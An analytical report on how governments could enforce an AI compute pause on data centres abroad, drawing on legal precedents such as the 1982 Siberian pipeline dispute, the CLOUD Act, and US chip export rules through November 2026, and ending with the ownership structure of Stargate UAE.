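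Berliet would not release Fruehauf-France from the contract. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary of the case for law students, cancelling it would have exposed Fruehauf-France to more than five million francs in damages. Berliet accounted for 40 percent of the company's exports, and more than 600 French employees would have lost their jobs if the company had collapsed.

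The French directors sued the American ones. A French commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract, and a Paris appeal court upheld the decision. The judges applied ordinary French company law, under which a majority may not use its power against the company's own interests. They found that the American directors had acted mainly to avoid personal liability in the United States.

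The US government imposed no penalty because the Treasury accepted that the American parent had not controlled its subsidiary while the administrator was in charge. The French ruling protected the parent as well as the workers, so a company that dislikes its home government's order may have an incentive to lose a lawsuit abroad.

### The Siberian pipeline ban

In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. Some European manufacturers already had American parts and could go on building turbines, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, even for products with nothing American in them, and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit* (Perlow,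 1983) cites a Commerce Department estimate that the extension affected about 13 licensees and seven subsidiaries. The ban also covered contracts they had already signed.

The statute behind the ban allowed the president to restrict exports by anyone "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", but did not define the phrase. The Commerce Department's regulations defined it to include any company, wherever organised, that Americans owned or controlled.

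The claim over licensees depended partly on contracts. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that since the early 1950s, foreign buyers and licensees of American technology were required to agree to follow American rules when reselling it to other countries. But Perlow points out that Washington had previously asked for such promises in advance, while the June ban also covered licensees that had made none.

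European governments responded with orders of their own. On 30 June Lord Cockfield, the British trade secretary, listed the American regulations as damaging to British trade under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980. On 2 August he used the same Act to forbid four companies to comply with them (Hansard, 1982). He told the House of Lords that he had limited the directions to these four to avoid escalating the dispute. France went further on 23 August with a requisition order requiring Dresser-France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to finish and deliver its compressors.

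The European Community (1982) set out the legal case against the ban in a memorandum to Washington. Citing *Barcelona Traction*, it argued that companies incorporated in Europe were not American, and that goods and technology have no nationality. It also pointed out that Washington had based the ban on the foreign policy section of its export law instead of the national security section. The United States therefore could not easily claim to be responding to a security threat, which might have justified regulating foreigners abroad.

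American law gave the Europeans some support. Cogswell (1984), in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*, notes that in the month the ban was extended, the US Supreme Court held that a Japanese company's wholly owned New York subsidiary was American because it was incorporated there. By that test, Dresser-France was a French company because it was incorporated in France.

### What the companies did

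Dresser-France had the earliest delivery date. On 26 August it loaded three of the 21 compressors in its contract onto a Soviet ship, under French police supervision. According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the Commerce Department asked for a penalty two hours after the ship sailed and obtained it the same day. The penalty cut Dresser-France off from all goods and technical data exported from the United States. Twelve days later the department narrowed it to oil and gas equipment.

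Dresser argued that the French order left it no choice because its employees in France faced civil and criminal penalties if they disobeyed. The US government replied that the company had encouraged France to issue the order. It also cited testimony from the head of Dresser's compressor group, which the Texan parent controlled. He had the authority to decide which government Dresser-France would obey, and he chose to disregard the American controls.

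That accusation matters for a pause because an operator that wanted to keep its chips running could quietly ask the host government to order it to, then tell its home government that it had no choice. Cogswell describes a draft of the Restatement from that period that would have made this tactic more effective. The draft accepted some American authority over American-owned companies abroad, but did not let the United States forbid anything the host state's law required.

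Other manufacturers made the same choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* (1982) reported that six turbines made by John Brown, one of the four British companies, left Glasgow on 9 September. Italian and German companies also shipped turbines, and the US government penalised them too. The US commerce secretary estimated that the penalties would cost Dresser-France, John Brown and two other companies between $75 million and $600 million each in lost sales over three years. American suppliers would lose about $600 million.

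Washington quickly punished companies that defied the 1982 pipeline ban and was able to do them real harm, but it could not prevent the deliveries because the compressors and turbines were already in Europe and their makers could finish them without further American help. A data centre that depends on its operator's headquarters would be more vulnerable to such an order.

### Sensor and the end of the ban

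American courts never decided whether the ban was lawful. Dresser asked a federal court in Washington to suspend its penalty, and the court refused twice without ruling on jurisdiction. A court in The Hague addressed the question in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982).

Sensor was a Dutch company with an American parent. It had agreed to sell a French company geophones, instruments for seismic surveys, that were destined for the Soviet Union. When it refused to deliver them because of the American ban, the buyer sued. The court considered three grounds on which the United States might have had authority over the sale:

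- Nationality did not help, because Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands. A 1956 treaty between the two countries treated companies as nationals of the state under whose law they were formed.
- The protective principle, which covers threats to a state's security, did not apply to a measure of foreign policy. Appleton summarises the court's view as limiting this ground to national security and the state's creditworthiness.
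- The effects doctrine failed because selling geophones to the Soviet Union had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

The court therefore ordered Sensor to deliver. Its reasoning on nationality is bad for a home state that wants to stop a foreign subsidiary's data centre, but its reasoning on security is more helpful. A government that ordered a pause because it feared a catastrophe could invoke the security ground that was missing in 1982, although a Dutch court would still decide for itself whether the danger was real. But Perlow notes that the protective principle, in the Restatement of the time, covered only conduct that developed legal systems generally treat as a crime. Training a large AI model would not meet that condition unless many states had already banned it.

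Sensor's customer won its lawsuit even though Sensor had been obeying its parent's home government. Data centre tenants could bring similar claims if the operator's local subsidiary switched off their chips without an order from the host state.

Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November 1982 and announced a "substantial agreement" with the Europeans on limiting credit to the Soviet Union and buying no more of its gas for the time being. Three hours later the French foreign ministry said that France was not a party to the agreement. France had always held that the ban was illegal and that Washington should drop it unconditionally.

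The US government did not give up its claim to authority over American companies' foreign subsidiaries. In a speech that Cogswell discusses, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam said that successive administrations had asserted this authority when substantial interests were at stake. He treated the conflict as a policy disagreement for diplomats to settle. A House committee was more worried about the economic damage. It estimated that the pipeline controls had lost American companies over $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs, and found that foreign customers now saw them as unreliable suppliers. American cloud companies would run the same risk if their government switched off foreign customers' computing, particularly if it did so more than once.

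### Emails in Dublin and the CLOUD Act

The best-known recent dispute began in December 2013, when a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. Its American staff could have retrieved them without help from anyone in Ireland.

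Ireland told the American courts that it would consider a request under the two countries' legal assistance treaty, but it did not forbid Microsoft to comply with the warrant. In *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), a federal appeals court decided that the 1986 American statute did not apply to emails stored abroad, because the invasion of the customer's privacy would take place in Ireland, where the emails were.

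The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act a month later, prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it, and the Court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide. Under the Act, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must preserve, back up or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are. The test is whether the company can get at the data, regardless of who owns the building that houses them.

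The CLOUD Act includes a limited procedure for conflicts with foreign law. A provider has 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand for a customer's data if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and that complying could break a foreign government's law. The court then weighs the two governments' interests, the likely penalties, the customer's location and nationality, the provider's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data another way in time.

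This procedure is available only if the foreign government has a special agreement with the United States. Ireland had none in 2018, so the procedure would not have helped Microsoft in the Dublin case. Where the procedure is unavailable, providers must rely on judges' general power to take foreign law into account.

The first two CLOUD Act agreements, with Britain and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. Each lets investigators in one country send orders directly to providers in the other, because both governments have removed the legal barriers to complying. The agreements are a useful model for a pause because they show that two governments can agree in advance to let a company obey either of them. But the agreement with Britain took effect three years after it was signed, so governments would have to arrange something similar before an emergency.

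### Laws against obeying foreign orders

European law, by contrast, limits when companies may comply with foreign demands for data. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's or authority's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A company may still transfer the data on another ground that the regulation allows, but if it has no lawful ground, it risks a fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU's Data Act adds a similar protection for non-personal data by requiring cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access that would conflict with European law.

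The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids any company incorporated in the EU, including an American company's subsidiary, to comply with the American sanctions laws listed in its annex. The EU adopted it in 1996, when the United States tried to penalise foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Commission can permit a company to comply if disobedience would cause serious damage.

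The EU's blocking statute has not stopped companies from complying with American sanctions. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU added them to the statute's annex, but the French oil company Total left Iran anyway. Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company whose parent group earned about half of its revenue in the United States, ended an Iranian bank's contracts. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that companies must obey the statute even if no American official has given them a direct order. However, it told national courts to consider how much a company would lose by disobeying the United States before forcing it to keep a contract. An American cloud company would have far more to lose than Telekom.

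Chinese law contains stronger barriers. Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, and the Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule. Under rules issued in January 2021, the Ministry of Commerce can also prohibit companies from complying with foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict their normal business with third countries. If a company complies anyway, a Chinese company harmed as a result may sue it for compensation.

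Richardson and colleagues note, however, that the United States and China have both passed laws requiring their own companies to answer government requests for data, wherever the data are stored. Governments tend to object to such authority mainly when another state uses it.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

A home state can enforce its orders much more easily when the company and its engineers are on its territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system for advanced models.

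This is good evidence that the US government can take an AI service away from users in many countries with an order to one American company. No foreign government had to approve the order, and none could have restored the models without Anthropic's help. In 1982 the US government acted just as quickly against Dresser-France, but the people and machines that determined the outcome were in France.

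The order is weaker evidence about stopping compute, because cloud providers can use the same chips for other work when a developer withdraws a model. It also lasted less than three weeks and required nothing of a foreign subsidiary whose host state had ordered the opposite. It would be a more persuasive precedent for a pause if it had required Anthropic's cloud providers to switch off their data centres abroad and they had done so.

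### Handing over data and stopping machines

People often cite the Microsoft case and the CLOUD Act first as precedents for authority over foreign data centres, but both concern orders to copy data, which differ in several practical ways from orders to stop machines.

| | Handing over data | Stopping the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | Staff with remote access | Staff with remote access, or anyone who controls the site's power |
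| How long the company must obey | Usually once | For the whole pause, perhaps two years |
| Who notices in the host state | Possibly nobody | Every customer, at once |
| What the host state can do afterwards | Punish the company | Punish the company, or take over the site and restart it |

The CLOUD Act covers the preservation, backup and disclosure of data, but does not give the US government power to order a data centre to stop. The government would need another statute to order a pause, and it might turn again to export controls (see "US export rules based on location and headquarters").

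European data rules also have little bearing on an order to suspend a training run. An operator that complies discloses nothing to a foreign government, so Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not forbid it. A shutdown could still conflict with the GDPR if it cut hospitals or banks off from personal data, because the regulation requires companies to keep their processing systems available and resilient. An operator could largely avoid this by switching off the AI chips and leaving storage and ordinary servers on.

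The blocking statute could apply to an American pause order, but only after the EU had added the relevant American law to the annex. In 2018 the EU took about three months to do this after the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement. National governments can be faster. Britain issued its directions 45 days after Reagan extended the pipeline ban, and France requisitioned the compressors after 66 days. Neither was in a hurry, since the first deliveries were not due until late August. An operator could suspend its foreign sites within hours, so the home state would probably prevail at first, and the dispute would be about whether the sites stayed off.

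At that point the cases of 1965 and 1982 are the better guide. The French court appointed an administrator to run Fruehauf-France, and a host state could do the same with an operator's local subsidiary. A cloud data centre would be harder to run than a trailer factory, because the parent company might have locked the accounts and encrypted the management software. Data centres whose chips belong to a local company with its own engineers would be much easier to restart.

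The home state could respond as Washington did in 1982, by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology. This would have little effect on a data center with working chips in the first week, but considerably more over a year or two without replacement parts and software updates. The pipeline ban collapsed after five months because America's own allies opposed it, and a pause imposed on unwilling host states might not last longer.

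### Treaties that cover both territory and nationality

Governments can avoid these conflicts by agreeing beforehand that the host and home states must give the same order. Two arms control treaties contain wording that partly provides for this.

Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international safeguards, including inspections, on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The duty covers activities on a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere", so a government cannot escape safeguards by moving a reactor programme to a friendly country. However, the clause does not specify when a private company's foreign subsidiary falls under a state's jurisdiction or control, which is the point on which the US and Dutch governments disagreed.

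Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) is more detailed. Each state must:

- prohibit people and companies on its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing anything that the convention forbids to states;
- allow no such activity in any place under its control;
- extend its criminal law to its own citizens who do these things anywhere in the world.

A chemist who makes nerve gas abroad can thus commit a crime under the laws of both countries, and neither government can object that the other has exceeded its authority. Article VII also requires states to give each other legal assistance in enforcing these duties.

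The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for conduct abroad applies only to natural persons, not to companies. The convention covers a company where it operates, but does not require its home state to regulate its foreign plants. A pause agreement with the same wording would bind American engineers at a data centre abroad but not the American company that employed them. This gap may be tolerable for chemical weapons, because a plant needs people on site who know what they are making. It would be serious for AI compute, where the home state acts mainly through the company.

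Published proposals for an AI pause have concentrated on problems other than conflicting orders. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing. The proposal is partly modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes and combines limits built into chips, a global register of hardware, checks on customers, and controls on production and export. Its examples of enforcement after a violation include seizing illicit chips and fining data centres. Under an agreement, host states would have to seize the chips, but both host and home states could impose fines.

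The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published a more complete draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities where inspectors could monitor its use. Existing AI services could continue, so the agreement would restrict most data centres less than Buterin's soft pause would.

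The draft places these duties on each member for the activities and chips within its jurisdiction. If the host and home states are both members, they may both claim the same cluster, but this does little harm because both must impose the same limits. The wording matters more when an American company has chips in a country that has not joined. If "jurisdiction" means territory, the United States has no duty regarding those chips, but if it includes companies by nationality, the United States must at least order the company to comply. A final agreement should define the term, given how much AI compute American companies own abroad.

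A pause agreement could include a clause that combines the two treaties' approaches and explicitly covers companies. Each member would order a stop to the use of all covered AI chips on its territory, whoever owned them, and of all covered chips abroad owned or operated by companies headquartered in that country or by their subsidiaries. It would also promise not to order any company to keep running chips that another member had told it to stop, and not to let customers sue the company for obeying. Under a similar promise, France could not have requisitioned Dresser's compressors, and Sensor's customer would have lost its case.

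## US export rules based on location and headquarters

US export law already combines territory and company headquarters, as a pause agreement might need to. Since October 2023, both have helped determine who needs a licence for advanced AI chips, and the government has changed how much weight each carries several times. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules.

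### The foreign direct product rule

Many AI chips never enter the United States. An Nvidia chip may go from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler in Malaysia and then to a data centre in Finland. The US government still claims authority over it under the foreign direct product rule, because it was made with American technology.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the version for advanced chips. A chip made abroad falls under US export law if it meets either of these conditions and is going to a destination that the rule covers:

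- It is the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself under US export law.
- It comes from a factory where the plant, or a major piece of its equipment, is the direct product of such American technology.

The second condition covers nearly all advanced chips, because their makers use American equipment. A chip that a British company designs and a Taiwanese company makes for a French data centre may therefore fall under US law, though none of the three companies is American. Whether the chip needs a licence depends on other provisions, which use location and headquarters.

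European governments rejected a similar US claim during the 1982 pipeline dispute, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality. The United States can enforce the claim more easily for chips. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC needs American machines, spare parts and customers, so it has strong reasons to comply with US rules. A data centre that already has its chips depends much less on the United States.

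### The October 2023 rule

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. That rule depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could still buy them for a subsidiary in another country. BIS issued revised rules on 17 October 2023 that closed this gap and covered more destinations. BIS said the revised rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture chips critical for military advantage.

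Under the revised rules, an exporter needed a licence if the chips were going to a country on BIS's lists of security concerns, which include the Gulf states. It also needed one, wherever the chips were going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

A Chinese company's data centre in Germany would need a licence because of the company's headquarters, and an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would need one because of its location (see "US companies' AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia").

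The headquarters test also disregards where a subsidiary is incorporated, which was the decisive fact for the Dutch court in the Sensor case.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced a much more ambitious system, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies were exempt from the restrictions, about 120 countries faced caps, and adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not get the chips. The allies included Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The middle group included India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

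The exemption for allies depended on both location and headquarters. As the text in AGORA shows, a company in an allied country could receive chips without a licence only if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in the United States or an allied country. An Emirati company's data centre in France would not have qualified. Buyers also had to certify that they would not rent out the chips to companies headquartered outside this group for training the most advanced closed models.

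For the middle group, BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them after that. BIS set allocations in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards the allocation.

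Companies could avoid the national caps by becoming "validated end users", which meant that BIS had approved them in advance. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that BIS split this programme in two partly because different parties may own a data centre, own its chips, guard it and use its computing. The two kinds of approval were:

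- Universal approval, for companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. It let them build data centres anywhere except in embargoed countries, within limits on how they distributed their chips.
- National approval, for companies from any country not under an arms embargo. It covered specified locations, and each company had its own limit there, separate from the host country's allocation.

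BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) gives the limits for universal approval. An American company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents would have had to distribute them as follows:

| Location | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and the 18 allies combined | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All other countries combined | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
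| Any one of these other countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company could have put 500,000 chips in the United States, 250,000 in Norway and 250,000 across at least four middle-group countries, since three could hold only 210,000. It would have had to own about 1.43 million chips worldwide to put 100,000 in Malaysia alone. A British company with universal approval faced the 75 and 7 percent limits but did not have to keep half its chips in the United States.

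American companies as a group would have met the 50 and 75 percent requirements easily, because they appear to keep at least 80 percent of their AI compute in the United States. The 7 percent ceiling was more likely to constrain them, because a company may want to build one very large site where land and electricity are cheap.

How much compute a middle-group country could host depended heavily on where the compute's owners were headquartered. At the end of 2025, the five American hyperscalers owned about 20 million H100-equivalents. If all five had received universal approval, they could have installed up to 1.4 million in Malaysia, 28 times the national allocation. The caps would therefore have restricted Malaysian companies far more than they restricted the total amount of compute in Malaysia.

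### Reasons, objections and withdrawal

The Biden administration wanted to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS said that more capable AI could help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance. Under the rule, companies and countries that accepted security conditions would get chips. The administration also wanted the rule to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries.

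As well as covering chips, the rule would have required licences to export the weights (the learned numerical values) of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Under another foreign direct product rule, a model trained abroad could fall under US law because it was trained on chips that were subject to US law.

Chip companies objected that the rule would reduce their sales and encourage foreign customers to look for Chinese suppliers. This concern was reasonable for the long term but weak for the next few years, since Huawei produces only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does. Governments in the middle group disliked being treated as less trustworthy. The unequal treatment was particularly awkward in the European Union, where France and Germany were exempt but Poland and Portugal faced caps, even though all four belong to the same single market.

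On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, records that BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement. The repeal and replacement both took 18 months. In the meantime, the October 2023 licence requirements continued to govern chip exports in practice, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid.

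### The November 2026 rule

The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. It repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. But according to Morrison Foerster, it kept the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The US government therefore still claimed broader authority over foreign-made chips than it had in 2023, even though it no longer required a licence for most destinations.

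BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS saw a high risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if BIS receives the required reports on their shipments. The rule also restricts chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other embargoed countries (see "Chinese companies' AI computing outside China and Malaysia").

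The same data centre could therefore need a licence under one rule but not under another:

| Company and location | October 2023 | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Chinese company in Germany | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| American company in Abu Dhabi | Licence | Licence or universal approval | Licence |
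| American company in Malaysia | No licence | Licence or universal approval | No licence, but reporting |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No licence | Licence within the national cap, or national approval | Licence |

In Malaysia, headquarters now matters more than location. BIS can exempt American companies because the US government can control them in other ways, including through orders to their parent companies. The reports may be more useful for a pause than licences would have been, because they should show BIS how many chips American companies are installing in the five countries. No public source provides this information.

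BIS also tries to influence host governments through external pressure. It will monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export control system.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need licences to receive goods under US export law. Traditionally, listing a company did not automatically restrict its separately incorporated subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities. This third test, based on ownership, can apply to a company whose location and headquarters would raise no concern.

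The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) linked the suspension to trade talks between the United States and China. Shortly before the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated the extension as part of the trade truce between the two countries. As of December 2026, the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

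For AI chips, the Affiliates Rule would matter mainly when the listed company is based outside China, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries everywhere. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department listed seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. If a company like Megaspeed owned 60 percent of a data centre operator in Japan, the listing would not automatically cover that operator while the Affiliates Rule was suspended.

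### US policy in December 2026

The direction of US policy is unsettled. The government tightened its rules in November but allows licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful successor to the H100. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares two possible policies by the resulting ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

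If President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing through American hyperscalers, the ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 by 2030. If the government cancels the H200 licences and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access, the ratio reaches 12 in 2027 and is between 5 and 17 by 2030, depending mainly on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between these two is most likely, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

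The inputs to these scenarios are uncertain, but the scenarios show how quickly the distribution of compute could change. At a ratio of 12, a pause without China would still cover most of the world's AI compute. At a ratio of 3, Chinese companies would have access to a third as much compute as was located in the United States, and leaving their government out of a pause would be much harder.

### Export controls on chips already installed

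The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Running a chip is not by itself any of these. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was outside its export rules, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrowed this position.

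BIS can regulate some chips that are already installed because a "transfer" includes a change in how someone uses an item, even if the item stays where it is. Morrison Foerster explain that a data centre that begins renting large amounts of computing to a Chinese company now needs a licence, even if its owner had no part in the original export. BIS gave data centres that were already doing this 90 days to get a licence "or face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

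A pause order would be a hard case for the same reason. If a chip has been used to train models since its delivery, continuing to train models on it is not a change of use, so the transfer rules would give BIS little basis to order a halt.

BIS also has authority over certain activities of "US persons", which it used in 2022 to stop Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China. It might try to use the same authority to stop American companies from running data centres abroad. This authority would cover the companies' foreign branches, which count as US persons, but generally not subsidiaries incorporated abroad. BIS could still forbid the American parent and its engineers from supporting a subsidiary, but this would be effective only if the data centre depended on their support.

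#### Licence conditions and inspections

BIS could prepare for a pause by requiring buyers, as a condition of new licences, to switch off the chips when BIS orders it. The certification in the AI Diffusion Rule was a partial precedent, because buyers had to promise in advance not to use the chips for certain customers' training runs. If the stock of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year and old chips stayed in use, chips delivered after the condition took effect would make up 60 percent of the stock after one year and 84 percent after two.

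However, the condition would apply only to exports that need a licence. Most shipments to allies do not need one, and neither do shipments to American companies in Malaysia. To cover these shipments, BIS would have to require licences for them again or make the same promise a condition of the exemptions. A foreign company could also break its promise if its own government told it to, and BIS would then have to impose penalties from abroad.

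Inspectors can check whether a buyer still has its chips, but they need the host state's consent to visit. CNAS warns that without location verification or other monitoring, no one can confirm that exported chips have not gone to someone else. Inspectors also see only what is happening on the day they visit. To verify a two-year pause, they would have to stay at the site or use continuous monitoring equipment.

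#### Spare parts and future supply

BIS can require licences for replacement parts and software updates. The export regulations also forbid people from using or servicing equipment they know was exported illegally. Withholding parts, updates and service works slowly. If a tenth of a data centre's working chips failed each year and the operator could replace none of them, 81 percent would still work after two years. That is a 19 percent reduction, while Buterin wants 90 to 99 percent. Losing a crucial network or cooling component could do more damage, but operators can keep spares or take parts from other machines.

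Russian airlines are a discouraging precedent. In 2022 the United States and the EU banned exports of aircraft parts to Russia, and BIS warned companies against servicing aircraft that it believed had flown there in breach of its rules. The airlines still kept many of their Boeing and Airbus jets in service, partly by taking parts from other aircraft and buying parts through intermediaries.

Refusing to supply future chips is a stronger threat in normal times. At the same growth rate, an operator that receives no new chips falls to 40 percent of its former share after one year and 16 percent after two. CNAS argues that the chip shortage has increased American leverage. TSMC has sold its capacity for the most advanced chips through 2028, and building a new factory takes two to four years or longer, so a buyer that loses its American supply cannot easily find another.

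The same threat would have less immediate force during a pause, because operators that obeyed could not use new chips either. The United States would mainly be threatening to withhold supplies after the pause ended. An operator that expected to keep growing would take that seriously, but a government that saw the pause as a chance to catch up might not, because its existing chips would be worth more while everyone else's were off. The threat would also weaken if China began exporting large numbers of competitive chips.

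## US companies' AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have abundant energy, open land and state funds looking to invest in AI. Since May 2025, the US government has allowed exports of advanced chips to both countries under certain conditions. In the largest projects, a Gulf company constructs the buildings and American companies run or rent the computing equipment inside, so the US and host governments each have some means of switching the chips off.

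### Stargate UAE

On 15 May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after the American data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

According to the US Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 builds the campus and American companies operate the data centres. The computing is for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

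Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE* names Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, as the developer of the buildings. The partners' joint press release, summarised in Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*, names OpenAI and Oracle as the site's operators. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips.

| Role | Who fills it | How firm this is |
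|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Probably the emirate or a company it controls | Inferred, since the announcement names no owner |
| Power supplier | Abu Dhabi's state-owned utilities | Firm |
| Buildings' owner | Khazna, part of G42 | Fairly firm |
| Chips' owner | Probably G42, perhaps partly Oracle | Uncertain |
| Operator | Oracle and OpenAI | Announced, but their division of work is unclear |
| Tenant | OpenAI, perhaps with Emirati customers later | Fairly firm |

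The owner of the chips matters most for a pause, and it is the least certain entry in the table. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the first export licences for Emirati projects went to American customers, including Oracle. G42 received approval a month later, in November 2025, for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

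The chips covered by G42's approval would not have filled the site. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents. At roughly 2.5 H100s per GB300, this is about 100,000 GB300 chips, so the approval covered about a third of them. (If the Commerce Department was counting modules with two processors each, the approval covered about 70 percent.) Either Oracle owns some of the first chips or G42 has bought more since.

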